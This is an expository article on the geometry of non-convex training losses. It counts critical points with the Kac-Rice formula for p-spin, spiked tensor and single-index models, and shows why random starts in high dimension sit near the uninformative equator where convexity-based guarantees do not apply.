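# Loss landscapes with exponentially many critical points, and why convexity assumptions fail for learning

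## Loss functions, critical points and where a random start lies

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters until a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data, is small. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts somewhere and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Many theorems guarantee that this procedure ends at a good solution, but only under assumptions about the shape of the loss. The classical assumption is convexity, which means roughly that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. The losses of most learning problems are not convex, and in several well-studied problems the number of points where the gradient is zero grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

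Anyone who wants to rely on such a theorem has to decide whether it covers the problem at hand. That takes several checks, and this is a convenient order for them:

- Count the critical points (the points of zero gradient) of a purely random function, as a yardstick for how rugged a landscape in many dimensions can be.
- Count them again for a loss built from data, where the answer depends on the number of samples per parameter.
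- See which of these counts extend to neural networks.
- Test whether the loss is convex, or close enough to convex for a convex guarantee.
- Test the weaker conditions, on saddle points and on smoothness, that other theorems use in place of convexity.
- Estimate how long training takes to leave the region where it starts.
- Find out whether the minima trap gradient descent.

### Losses and gradient descent

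A simple example is a model with one parameter x, which predicts a label y as x times an input a. Its loss on one data point is the squared error (y − xa)². If the inputs are standard Gaussian and y = 2a plus noise of variance 1, the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution, is (x − 2)² + 1. This is a parabola with its minimum at the true slope, x = 2. Learners can't compute the population loss in practice because they don't have the whole distribution, so they compute the empirical loss, which is the average over their n samples. In this example, the empirical loss is a slightly different parabola, with its minimum about 1/√n away from the true slope.

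With N parameters, the gap depends on the sample ratio α = n/N. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, estimate that the gradients of the two losses differ by about √(N/n), or 1/√α, at all parameter values at once, provided the loss is reasonably smooth.

Gradient descent replaces x by x − η∇L(x), where ∇L is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss L and η is the step size. On L = x² with η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) draws a fresh sample at each step, follows the gradient of the loss on that sample, and discards the sample. The number of steps therefore equals the number of samples. Each step is noisy, but its average over the draw is a gradient descent step on the population loss. An algorithm that passes over the same n samples repeatedly descends the empirical loss instead. The two landscapes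 can look very different, so a guarantee for online SGD does not automatically apply to repeated passes.

### Critical points, the Hessian and convexity

The function (x² − 1)² has three critical points: minima at −1 and 1, and a local maximum at 0. Adding 0.3x lowers the left-hand minimum to about −0.31 and raises the right-hand one to about 0.29. The right-hand one is now a spurious minimum, a local minimum whose loss is above the global minimum. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 2 converges to it.

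Two variables allow another kind of critical point, the saddle. The function u² − w² has one at the origin, where its gradient is zero and it curves upward along u and downward along w. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its eigenvalues here are 2 and −2. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, which is the number of independent directions in which the surface curves downward. It is 0 for the bowl u² + w², 1 for the saddle and 2 for the dome −u² − w².

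A saddle traps gradient descent for good only from starts that lie exactly on the ridge leading into it, but it can delay descent from other starts, and the delay is longer the closer the start lies to the ridge. With η = 0.1, each step on u² − w² multiplies u by 0.8 and w by 1.2. It takes 38 steps for w to grow from 0.001 to 1, and 76 steps from 0.000001.

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. A twice-differentiable function is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. Convexity is a useful assumption because every critical point of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. The double well (x² − 1)² is not convex, since its second derivative, 12x² − 4, is negative for x between about −0.58 and 0.58.

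A non-convex loss need not have local minima that trap gradient descent. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) gives the example of the loss −½ xᵀMx, where M is a symmetric matrix and x is confined to a sphere in N dimensions. Its critical points are the N eigenvectors of M and their negatives, so there are only 2N of them. Movement on the sphere has N − 1 independent directions, so the index of a critical point runs from 0 to N − 1. In three dimensions, the six critical points are two minima on opposite sides of the sphere, two saddles and two maxima. Although the loss is not convex, both minima are global, and gradient descent finds one of them from almost any starting point.

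### A landscape that depends on one number

Most of the sharp results about non-convex learning concern the single-index model. Each input a is a list of N independent standard Gaussian numbers. The label depends on the input only through its projection on a hidden unit vector v, the signal: y = f(a·v), possibly with added noise. The learner knows the activation f and must find v by searching the unit sphere for a vector x that makes the squared error (y − f(a·x))² small. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) run online SGD on this sphere by taking a small step along the surface and then rescaling x to length 1.

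Progress is measured by the overlap m = x·v, which is 1 when x equals the signal, 0 when the two are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Although x lies on a sphere in thousands of dimensions, the population loss depends only on m and can be written as a function φ(m) on the interval from −1 to 1. This is because the error on a sample depends on the input only through a·x and a·v. Both are standard Gaussian with correlation m, so m determines their joint distribution and therefore the average error.

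Two activations will serve as running examples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove an exact formula for φ which, without noise, gives:

- phase retrieval, f(z) = z²: φ(m) = 4(1 − m²)
- the cubic activation, f(z) = z³ − 3z: φ(m) = 12(1 − m³)

The curve for phase retrieval peaks at height 4 when m = 0 and falls to zero on both sides. It has two global minima, v and −v, because squaring removes the sign of the projection and no data can restore it. The cubic curve starts at 24 for m = −1, falls, levels out at height 12 at m = 0, and then falls again to its only minimum at m = 1. Starting with a negative overlap is therefore harmless for phase retrieval but a handicap for the cubic. Ben Arous and colleagues note that in such problems, training from a negative overlap quickly approaches m = 0 and meets the flat stretch there.

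Both curves are horizontal at m = 0, so every point of the sphere perpendicular to the signal is a critical point of the population loss. Near m = 0 the slopes are small, −8m for phase retrieval and −36m² for the cubic. For a loss with a saddle like that of phase retrieval, *Escaping mediocrity* (2023) compares the landscape on the sphere to a golf course, flat everywhere except for one hole at the signal. At m = 0, this loss curves downward only in the direction of the signal and is level in all others.

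That would matter little if training rarely visited this part of the sphere.

### Where a random start lies

If nothing is known about the signal, the natural starting point is one drawn uniformly from the sphere. This is still the standard assumption in recent theory, such as *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026). How large is the starting point's overlap with v likely to be?

Ros gives a short argument for the typical size of the overlap m. If v is the first axis, m is the first coordinate of x. The squares of the N coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of m² is 1/N. A random start therefore has an overlap of about 1/√N, positive or negative.

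The full distribution follows from the area of a thin belt around the sphere at latitude m, as *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) derives it. The cross-section of the sphere at that latitude is a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − m²), one dimension lower, and its area is proportional to the radius to the power N − 2. The belt lies at a slant to the axis, which contributes a further factor of 1/√(1 − m²). The product gives the density of the overlap:

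p(m) is proportional to (1 − m²)^((N−3)/2).

For N = 3, an ordinary globe, the exponent is zero and the density is flat: belts of equal height have equal area, and a quarter of all starts have an overlap above 0.5. For large N the exponent is large, and the density collapses onto m = 0. The formula gives these figures:

| Dimension N | Typical overlap, 1/√N | Chance of an overlap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
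| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 0.058 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 3000 | 0.018 | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |

The last entry agrees with the general bounds on the area of a spherical cap in *Asymptotic Bounds on the Combinatorial Diameter of Random Polytopes* (2021), which place it between 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ and 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰. For quick estimates in other problems, *On the Maximal Gaussian Perimeter of Convex Sets, Revisited* (2025) lists a simpler standard bound, by which the chance of an overlap above r is at most exp(−Nr²/2). For N = 3000 and r = 0.5 this gives about 10⁻¹⁶³, which is far larger than the actual chance but still small enough to rule out such an overlap in practice.

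If the signal is the north pole, the points with overlap near zero form a band around the equator. In high dimensions, this band holds almost all of the sphere's volume. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) show in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* that a random start has overlap above c/√N with probability at most exp(−c²/4)/c, whatever the dimension. They also prove a lower bound on this probability, which implies that a start with overlap somewhat above 1/√N is not rare.

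Drawing many random starts and keeping the best one helps very little. For N = 3000, the largest overlap among a million starts is typically about 0.09, and reaching 0.5 would take more than 10¹⁸⁹ draws.

The equator is also called the high-entropy region. The term comes from statistical physics, where the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the number of detailed arrangements that produce it. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) uses "entropic factor" in this sense, for the number of ways in which a set of particles can produce one overall density. On the sphere, the state is the overlap m, the arrangements are the points that share it, and the logarithm of their volume is, to leading order, N times ½ log(1 − m²). This is largest at m = 0. At m = 0.5, ½ log(1 − m²) is −0.144, and multiplying by N = 3000 and taking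 the exponential gives about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. The factors in the exact formula that vary more slowly with N reduce this to 7 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

### The search phase and the descent phase

Accounts of stochastic gradient descent often divide a training run into a search phase, when the algorithm has little information about where the solution is, and a descent phase, when it is close enough for the gradient to lead it there quickly. Ben Arous and colleagues define these phases by the overlap. The search phase lasts until the overlap reaches some positive value that stays fixed as N grows, an event known as weak recovery, and the descent phase is everything after that. The exact value is a matter of convention, and Bruna and colleagues use ½.

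Theory for a small, fixed number of dimensions could leave out the search phase. It concerns how fast the error falls in the long run, and an initial phase of fixed length doesn't change that rate. One can therefore discard this phase as burn-in and assume that the algorithm starts near the solution, where the loss is often bowl-shaped. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, this reasoning sometimes motivates the assumption that the loss is convex or nearly so. Starting near the solution is a plausible assumption when N is 3, because one random start in four already has an overlap above 0.5.

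In high dimension the length of the burn-in depends on N, and a theorem that omits it may leave out most of the training. Ben Arous and colleagues show the effect of the starting point in simulations with N = 3000. From random starts, they ran phase retrieval on 300,000 samples (α = 100) and the cubic activation on 90 million (α = 30,000). In both cases, reaching a sizeable overlap took nearly all the data, and the four runs took visibly different paths there. When they started instead from an overlap of 0.5, with 1.5 million samples for each activation, the choice of activation hardly mattered. Both problems converged rapidly, and the runs stayed close together and followed the curve predicted by gradient descent on the population loss.

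Four runs per setting are a small sample, but the same paper proves that, for a broad class of losses that includes both examples, the descent from any fixed positive overlap to nearly full overlap takes a number of samples at most proportional to N. How the length of the search phase grows with N depends on how flat φ is at the equator. Bruna and colleagues also find, for some non-Gaussian inputs, that most of the steps go into leaving the equator when the loss is flat enough there.

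The starting point is one of the assumptions to look for in any convergence theorem. A guarantee that holds from an overlap of 0.5 onwards may be correct and still apply to a random start in 3000 dimensions with a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰. It becomes useful if another method supplies the start. For phase retrieval, Bruna and Hsu describe such a method, which estimates the signal by the leading eigenvector of the matrix obtained by averaging y(aaᵀ − I) over the samples, where I is the identity matrix. It needs a number of samples proportional to N. Gradient descent can then start from this estimate, and *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) analyses this combination. For the cubic activation, the same matrix averages to zero and its eigenvectors carry no information about v, so the method fails in this form.

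Assumptions that hold only near the solution are also suspect because the smooth curve φ(m) describes the population loss, which is a poor guide to the empirical loss at the equator. At a typical start for N = 3000, the slope of φ is about 0.15 for phase retrieval and 0.012 for the cubic. The sampling error in the gradient is of order 1/√α, or about 0.3 at ten samples per parameter, ignoring constants. This error can cancel the slope and create critical points that the population loss does not have. In *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018) studied a related model, a random function plus a term that favours one direction. They found exponentially many minima in a band around the equator when that term is weak.

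## Counting the critical points of a random function

A function of many variables can have exponentially many critical points even if its formula is very simple. An example is the sum of N copies of the double well (x² − 1)², one for each coordinate:

L(x) = (x₁² − 1)² + (x₂² − 1)² + … + (x_N² − 1)².

The gradient of f(x) = Σ(xᵢ² − 1)², a function of N variables, is zero exactly when every coordinate equals −1, 0 or 1, so f has 3^N critical points. At a minimum every coordinate is −1 or 1, so there are 2^N minima. For N = 20, there are about 3.5 billion critical points, of which about 1.05 million are minima.

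Such numbers are easier to compare by their exponential growth rate, the complexity Σ. Σ is the natural logarithm of the number, divided by N, in the limit of large N, so the number is roughly exp(NΣ). Here Σ is log 3 ≈ 1.10 for all critical points and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the minima.

In this example the loss at a critical point equals its index, because each coordinate at 0 adds 1 to the loss and one direction in which the surface curves downward. Critical points with a high loss are therefore saddles with many downward directions, and only those with the lowest loss are minima. Random functions behave similarly.

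A large number of critical points does not make a function hard to minimise. All 2^N minima of this function are global, and gradient descent finds one from almost anywhere because each coordinate settles into a well independently of the others. But adding 0.3x to each copy leaves only one of these minima global. If the starting coordinates are spread evenly around zero, each has only slightly more than a one-half probability of ending in the better well. For N = 20, gradient descent therefore reaches the global minimum in only a few runs out of a million.

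### The Kac-Rice formula

When the coordinates of a function do not separate like this, listing its critical points is infeasible, but if the function is random, the Kac-Rice formula gives their expected number. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) traces the formula to Marc Kac, who in 1943 counted the real roots of polynomials with random coefficients. Kac's result implies that a polynomial of degree 1000 with independent standard Gaussian coefficients has on average only about 5 real roots.

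The counting method is simplest for a random function L of one variable, whose critical points are the zeros of the slope L′. We mark every place where the slope lies within a narrow window of width ε around zero. Near a critical point the slope changes at the rate |L″|, so it stays in the window over a stretch of length ε/|L″|. Weighting each marked place by |L″|/ε therefore makes each critical point contribute 1 to the total, whatever its curvature. Averaging this total over the random function and letting ε shrink to zero gives the expected number of critical points.

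In N dimensions the same reasoning leads to

E[number of critical points] = ∫ P_x(0) · E[ |det ∇²L(x)| given that ∇L(x) = 0 ] dx.

The factor P_x(0) is the probability density of the gradient at zero, and it measures how likely the surface is to be flat at x. The determinant of the Hessian, which is the product of its eigenvalues, replaces L″. The formula uses its absolute value because otherwise critical points of odd index would count as −1 and cancel most of the others. The integral sums the contributions from all points x. To count only the minima, or only the critical points at a certain loss, we keep only those cases inside the expectation.

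A random wave on a circle shows how the three parts combine. Let L(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ, with a and b independent standard Gaussian. This function always has exactly two critical points, a peak and a trough. At any θ, its slope is standard Gaussian, so the slope's density at zero is 1/√(2π). Its second derivative is also standard Gaussian and independent of the slope, and its average absolute value is √(2/π). Multiplying the density by this average gives 1/π, and integrating over the circle, whose length is 2π, gives the expected count of 2.

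### Random matrices supply the determinant

In high dimension, the difficult part is computing the average of the determinant, which is a product of thousands of interdependent eigenvalues. *Landscape complexity beyond invariance and the elastic manifold* (2021) credits Yan Fyodorov with the 2004 breakthrough of using the Kac-Rice formula in growing dimension by studying the determinants of large random matrices. In *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (2010), Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý used a variant of this approach to obtain rigorous results for the pure p-spin function.

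The p-spin function is a random polynomial of degree p on the unit sphere in N dimensions. For p = 3 it is

L(x) = Σ J_ijk x_i x_j x_k,

where i, j and k each run from 1 to N and the N³ coefficients J_ijk are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Physicists introduced it as a model of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, and it later became a common comparison for the losses of neural networks. At any one point of the sphere, L is a standard Gaussian variable. The sphere has no preferred direction, so the integrand of the Kac-Rice formula is the same everywhere and the integral is just the integrand times the area of the sphere. In addition, the gradient at a point is independent of both the loss and the Hessian there, so the condition that the gradient is zero does not alter the average of the determinant.

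Auffinger and colleagues show that, at a point where the loss is L, the Hessian has the same distribution as

(a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries) − pL · I.

The off-diagonal entries have variance p(p − 1), the diagonal entries have twice that, and I is the identity matrix. The shift −pL comes from the geometry of the sphere. A polynomial of degree p grows as the p-th power of the distance from the centre, so its outward slope is pL. A path along the sphere bends inward, which changes the polynomial's curvature along the path by −pL in every direction.

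For large N, the eigenvalues of the Gaussian matrix fill the interval between −2√(p(p − 1)N) and 2√(p(p − 1)N) with a semicircular density. The lecture notes by Bonnaire and colleagues derive this by treating the eigenvalues as particles that repel one another inside a bowl. Because every pair of particles interacts, the probability of a visibly different density is about exp(−cN²) for some constant c. The other factors in the Kac-Rice formula are of order exp(cN), so we can treat the density as fixed. The logarithm of |det| is then N times the average of log|eigenvalue| over the shifted semicircle.

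Nothing more is needed for the total. Most critical points have a loss close to zero on the relevant scale, so it is enough to multiply the factors at L = 0, keeping only what grows or shrinks exponentially:

| Factor | Leading order | Value for p = 3, N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the sphere | (2πe/N)^(N/2) | 10⁻⁸⁸⁴ |
| Density of the gradient at zero | (2πp)^(−N/2) | 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
| Average absolute determinant | (p(p − 1)N/e)^(N/2) | 10¹⁶⁷² |
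| Product | (p − 1)^(N/2) | 10¹⁵⁰ |

The total complexity is therefore ½ log(p − 1), or about 0.347 for p = 3. A sharper formula in the same paper multiplies the estimated average number of critical points by 4√2·√N/√(π(p − 2)). For p = 3 and N = 1000, this factor is about 100, which raises the average from roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁵² and so barely changes the exponent.

### Loss level and index

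The shift −pL links the loss at a critical point to its index. At L = 0 the semicircle is centred on zero, so half of the eigenvalues are negative. A lower loss moves the semicircle to the right and leaves fewer eigenvalues below zero. The level u = L/√N lets us compare losses across dimensions. The left edge of the semicircle touches zero when u falls to −2√((p − 1)/p), which is about −1.633 for p = 3.

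The number of critical points also depends on the level. The Gaussian density of the loss contributes −u²/2 to the complexity, and the determinant, which grows as the semicircle moves away from zero, gives back pu²/(4(p − 1)). Between the threshold and its mirror image at positive loss, the result is

Σ(u) = ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)u²/(4(p − 1)).

Below the threshold the count falls faster, since the smallest eigenvalue would have to lie outside its usual range. For p = 3 and N = 1000, the leading-order figures are:

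| Level u | Share of directions that curve downward | Number of critical points near this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| −0.82 | 20% | 10¹¹⁴ |
| −1.22 | 7% | 10⁶⁹ |
| −1.633 (threshold) | 0% | 6 × 10⁵ |
| −1.657 (lowest minimum) | 0% | about 1 |

Nearly all minima thus lie in a thin layer at the bottom of the loss range. At N = 1000 the loss ranges from about −52.4 to 52.4, and this layer extends from −52.4 to −51.6. Descent from a random point on the sphere starts at a loss of about ±1, where critical points are saddles with hundreds of downward directions.

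Auffinger and colleagues prove that the probability of finding even one minimum more than a fixed distance above the threshold is at most of order exp(−cN²), and that the same bound holds for saddles of any fixed index. They also prove that the critical points of low index are arranged in layers. For p = 3, only minima occur between the lowest level, −1.657, and about −1.653. Saddles of index 1 can appear just above that, followed by saddles of index 2, and so on up to the threshold.

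The complexity of the minima is the value of Σ(u) at the threshold, where they are most numerous:

Σ(minima) = ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)/p.

For p = 3 this is 0.3466 − 0.3333 = 0.0132. At N = 1000 the formula gives exp(13.2), or about 560,000 minima, so only one critical point in 10¹⁴⁵ is a minimum. The leading order is a poor approximation here because 0.0132 is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Auffinger and colleagues also give an exact expression for the average, in terms of the lowest eigenvalue of a random matrix. With the known fluctuations of this eigenvalue included, the average at N = 1000 is between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹. For higher degrees there are far more minima, 10²¹ for p = 4 and 10¹³⁰ for p = 10 to leading order.

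The case p = 2 provides a check, because the function is then a quadratic form on the sphere, like −½ xᵀMx, with only 2N critical points. Both complexities are zero, as they should be for a number that does not grow exponentially. The exact expression also gives a total of 2N, with an average of 2 critical points for each index from 0 to N − 1. At N = 1000, going from a quadratic to a cubic polynomial increases the count from 2000 to more than 10¹⁵⁰.

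### Adding a signal

The p-spin function is pure noise, whereas a learning problem also contains something to be learned. The spiked tensor model adds it in the simplest way. A tensor is an array of numbers with p indices. The learner observes one that consists of a signal, λ times the p-fold product of a hidden unit vector v with itself, plus Gaussian noise. To estimate v, it minimises

L(x) = −λmᵖ + (p-spin noise)/√(2N)

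over the unit sphere, where m is again the overlap x·v and λ is the signal strength. Averaging over the noise leaves −λmᵖ, which plays the part of the population loss. Up to constants, this is the curve of phase retrieval for p = 2 and of the cubic activation for p = 3. The noise is an idealisation, and a loss that is a sum over data needs its own count.

Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, compute the average number of critical points at each overlap for p ≥ 3. For overlaps from zero up to a limit that depends on λ, the complexity is

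Σ(m) = ½ log(p − 1) + ½ log(1 − m²) − pλ²m^(2p−2)(1 − m²) + (p/(p − 2))λ²m^(2p).

The first term is the complexity of pure noise. The second is the volume term, which also keeps a random start near the equator. The third term reduces the number of critical points because of the signal's pull. At overlap m, the signal tilts the surface towards v with a slope of pλm^(p−1)√(1 − m²), and a critical point can exist only where the noise cancels this slope. The last term offsets part of that reduction, because the signal also shifts the loss at which critical points occur, which makes the determinant larger.

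Without a signal, only the first two terms remain. The noise produces critical points at the same average density everywhere on the sphere, but far more of the sphere's area lies near the equator. For p = 3 and N = 1000, the leading-order count is 10¹⁵⁰ at m = 0, 10⁸⁸ at m = 0.5, and about 1 at m = 0.71. A randomly chosen critical point is therefore about as close to perpendicular to v as a random starting point is.

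Turning on the signal removes critical points from the intermediate overlaps first. For p = 3 the formula gives the following picture for positive overlaps:

| Signal strength λ | Exponentially many critical points up to overlap | Separate critical points near the signal, at overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | none |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.999 |

The outer edge of the band does not move until λ = 0.816. At that value, the complexity near the signal reaches zero, which means the average number of critical points there is no longer exponentially small. As λ grows further, these points move towards v and the band contracts towards the equator, with a width proportional to λ^(−1/(p−1)).

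The minima lie in an even narrower band, with a width proportional to λ^(−1/(p−2)), because the signal contributes a downward curvature in its own direction. Once this curvature is strong enough, it pushes one eigenvalue of the Hessian out of the semicircle and below zero, which turns a minimum into a saddle that descends towards v. The most numerous minima, those at the threshold level, become saddles first, at an overlap of about 0.1 for p = 3 and λ = 3.

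For p ≥ 3, the slope and curvature of −λmᵖ are both zero on the equator, m = 0, so a critical point of the noise there remains a critical point with the same Hessian, however large λ is. This is the main reason to expect exponentially many critical points in the high-entropy region. That region holds almost all the volume, and therefore almost all the critical points that noise creates, and if the population loss is flat enough there, it does not remove them.

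How flat is flat enough? Ros and colleagues answer this by keeping the cubic noise (p = 3) and varying the power of m in the signal term:

- With a signal term −λm, the surface slopes towards the signal even at the equator. The whole band of minima drifts towards v as λ grows, and at λ ≈ 1.22 it shrinks to a single minimum.
- With −λm², the shape of phase retrieval, the slope at the equator is zero but the curvature is not. Critical points there survive at first, while the band splits into a part around the equator and a part near each of the two signal directions. At λ ≈ 1.03 the downward curvature has turned the last of the equatorial minima into saddles, and only two minima are left, close to v and −v.
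- With −λm³, the shape of the cubic activation, an isolated minimum separates from the band at λ ≈ 0.82 and becomes the deepest one at λ ≈ 0.85. The band around the equator narrows but does not disappear at any fixed λ.

In the cubic case there is a wide range of signal strengths in which the lowest minimum lies near the signal but most minima do not. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues estimate how strong the signal must be for a random start to fall outside the band of uninformative minima. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N with the signal, so the band's width, λ^(−1/(p−2)), must be smaller than that, which requires λ to be at least of order N^((p−2)/2). For p = 3 and N = 1000 this is about 32, ignoring constants, compared with 0.85 for the lowest minimum to lie near the signal. They present the argument as a heuristic, but it gives the same scaling as an earlier proof for power iteration,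 a simple algorithm for the same problem. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019) examines whether gradient descent actually stops in such minima, using a model that adds a noisy matrix to the noisy tensor.

### The average count and the typical count

The Kac-Rice formula gives the average number of critical points over all draws of the random function, which can be far from the number in a typical draw. Suppose the number is exp(N) with probability exp(−N/2) and zero otherwise. The average is then exp(N/2), which grows exponentially with N. For N = 20 the average is about 22,000, but only about one draw in 22,000 has any critical points, and that draw has about 485 million.

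For this reason there are two kinds of complexity. The annealed complexity, which the formulas above describe, is the growth rate of the average number of critical points. The quenched complexity is the growth rate of the typical number, and is found by averaging the logarithm of the count. If the ordinary draws in the example have a count of 1 instead of 0, so that the logarithm exists, the annealed complexity is ½ and the quenched complexity is 0.

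The average is always an upper bound. Where the annealed complexity is negative, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of even one critical point is exponentially small, so the empty regions in the spiked tensor model are empty in almost every draw. But a positive annealed complexity does not prove that a typical draw has any critical points. *The complexity of spherical p-spin models* (Subag, 2015) cites a result for sums of p-spin functions of different degrees. For some of these mixtures, there are loss levels below which the average number of critical points is exponentially large, while the probability that any exist tends to zero.

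Computing the second moment, the average of the squared count, can rule this out. If it is close to the square of the average count, the count is rarely far from its average. In the example above, the ratio of the two is exp(N/2). Subag proves that for the pure p-spin function with p ≥ 3, the ratio tends to 1 for critical points below any level between the lowest minimum and the threshold. The actual count divided by its average therefore also tends to 1. Since nearly all the critical points in that range are minima, a typical draw for p = 3 has about exp(0.0132N) minima.

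The proof applies the Kac-Rice formula to pairs of critical points, which requires the determinants of two correlated random matrices. It shows that nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular. The function's values at the two points of such a pair are nearly independent, so the number of pairs is close to the square of the average number of points.

Above the threshold, where most critical points are saddles, the evidence is slightly weaker. Subag and Zeitouni (2021), in *Concentration of the complexity of spherical pure p-spin models at arbitrary energies*, prove that the ratio tends to 1 there for p ≥ 32. They expect the same for all p ≥ 3, but for smaller p it is only known that the second moment and the squared average have the same exponential growth rate. The total of 10¹⁵⁰ is for p = 3, so only this weaker result applies to it.

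With a signal, the two complexities can differ. *Topological complexity of spiked random polynomials and finite-rank spherical integrals* (2023) lists the spiked tensor model among those in which the typical and average counts disagree even in their growth rates. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues likewise stress that their formulas concern averages only. To find the typical number, Ros and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. It rests on the identity

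log 𝒩 = limit of (𝒩ⁿ − 1)/n as n tends to 0,

where 𝒩 is the number of critical points at a given loss and overlap and n is here the number of copies, or replicas, of a critical point. For whole numbers n, the average of 𝒩ⁿ counts groups of n critical points, and a version of the Kac-Rice formula can evaluate it. The result depends on the overlaps between the members of a group. Ros and colleagues assume that these overlaps are all equal, obtain a formula in n, and extend it to n = 0. Neither the assumption nor the extension has a proof here, so the result is not rigorous.

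The calculation confirms most of what the averages suggest. Setting n = 1 recovers the annealed formula, and with a signal the quenched complexity is generally lower than the annealed complexity. The two agree at the isolated minimum near v and, for the cubic signal, on the equator, where the critical points are those of the pure p-spin function and Subag's theorem applies to the minima below the threshold. The values of λ for the three signal terms come from this calculation of typical numbers, as does the finding that the band of minima around the equator survives at every fixed strength of a cubic signal.

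## Counting critical points when the loss is built from data

In the p-spin function and the spiked tensor model, the random numbers enter the loss linearly, so the loss at any fixed point is a Gaussian variable. A training loss depends on its data nonlinearly. In phase retrieval, for example, the loss on one sample is ((a·x)² − (a·v)²)², a nonnegative polynomial of degree four in the coordinates of the input a. Averaging over n samples makes the loss at a fixed point approximately Gaussian near its mean, by the central limit theorem. But a Kac-Rice count depends on events with probability of order exp(−cN), for which this approximation fails when n is only a fixed multiple of N.

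Two simplifications used to count the critical points of the p-spin function also fail for a training loss. The p-spin function's gradient at a point is independent of its value and Hessian there, but in a training loss the same samples determine all three. The Hessian of a training loss is also a sum of n matrices, one for each sample, rather than a matrix with independent entries.

### Fixing the projections

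Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, extended the Kac-Rice method to such losses. Their approach works when the loss on a sample depends on the input only through two projections, z = a·x on the parameter vector and s = a·v on the signal. The training loss is then

L(x) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, sᵢ),

where i runs over the n samples and x lies on the unit sphere. For phase retrieval, ℓ(z, s) = (z² − s²)².

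The calculation starts by fixing the overlap m and all n pairs (zᵢ, sᵢ). This leaves N − 2 components of each input free, those perpendicular to both x and v, and they are still independent standard Gaussian numbers. Let bᵢ be the vector of these components. Apart from its component along the signal, the gradient is

(1/n) Σ ℓ′(zᵢ, sᵢ) bᵢ,

where ℓ′ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to z. This is a sum of Gaussian vectors with fixed weights, so it is exactly Gaussian. Each coordinate has variance A/n, where A is the average of ℓ′² over the samples, and the density at zero follows directly.

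Apart from one row and column for the direction of the signal, the Hessian is

(1/n) Σ ℓ″(zᵢ, sᵢ) bᵢbᵢᵀ − t·I.

The sum is a sample covariance matrix of the vectors bᵢ with weights ℓ″, some of which may be negative. The shift t is the average of zℓ′, the outward slope of the loss, and has the same role as pL in the p-spin function. For large N, a version of the Marchenko-Pastur equation from random matrix theory gives the density of the eigenvalues. Requiring the gradient to be zero changes the Hessian only by a low-rank matrix, which does not change this density.

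The loss, the density of the gradient and the eigenvalues of the Hessian now depend on the data only through ν, the joint law of z and s across the samples. At a typical point with overlap m, ν is close to μₘ, the law of two standard Gaussian variables with correlation m. At a critical point, ν can be quite different from μₘ, so counting critical points requires the probability of every possible ν.

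By Sanov's theorem, the probability that n independent draws from μₘ have an empirical joint distribution close to ν is about exp(−nH(ν|μₘ)), where H is the relative entropy, the average under ν of the logarithm of the ratio of ν's density to μₘ's. For example, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a relative entropy of 0.020 with respect to a fair coin. To leading order, 1000 tosses of a fair coin therefore give 600 heads with probability exp(−20).

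### The annealed formula

The average number of critical points is an integral over all laws ν, and for large N the law with the largest contribution determines its growth rate. At overlap m and loss level e, this gives the annealed complexity:

Σ(m, e) = ½(1 + log α) + ½ log(1 − m²) + max over ν of [−½ log A(ν) + κ(ν) − αH(ν|μₘ)].

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ½(1 + log α) − ½ log A(ν) | Area of the sphere times the density of the gradient at zero |
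| ½ log(1 − m²) | Share of the sphere at overlap m |
| κ(ν) | Average of log\|eigenvalue\| of the Hessian, from the determinant |
| −αH(ν\|μₘ) | Probability that the samples have joint law ν |

The maximum runs over laws ν under which the average of ℓ equals the loss level e and the average of (s − mz)ℓ′ is zero. The second condition means that the gradient also vanishes along the signal.

The factor α in the last term makes departures from μₘ less likely when there are more samples per parameter. As α tends to infinity, ν must approach μₘ. The condition on the gradient along the signal then becomes φ′(m) = 0, where φ(m) is the population loss at overlap m. For phase retrieval, this means that critical points between v and −v can remain only on the equator.

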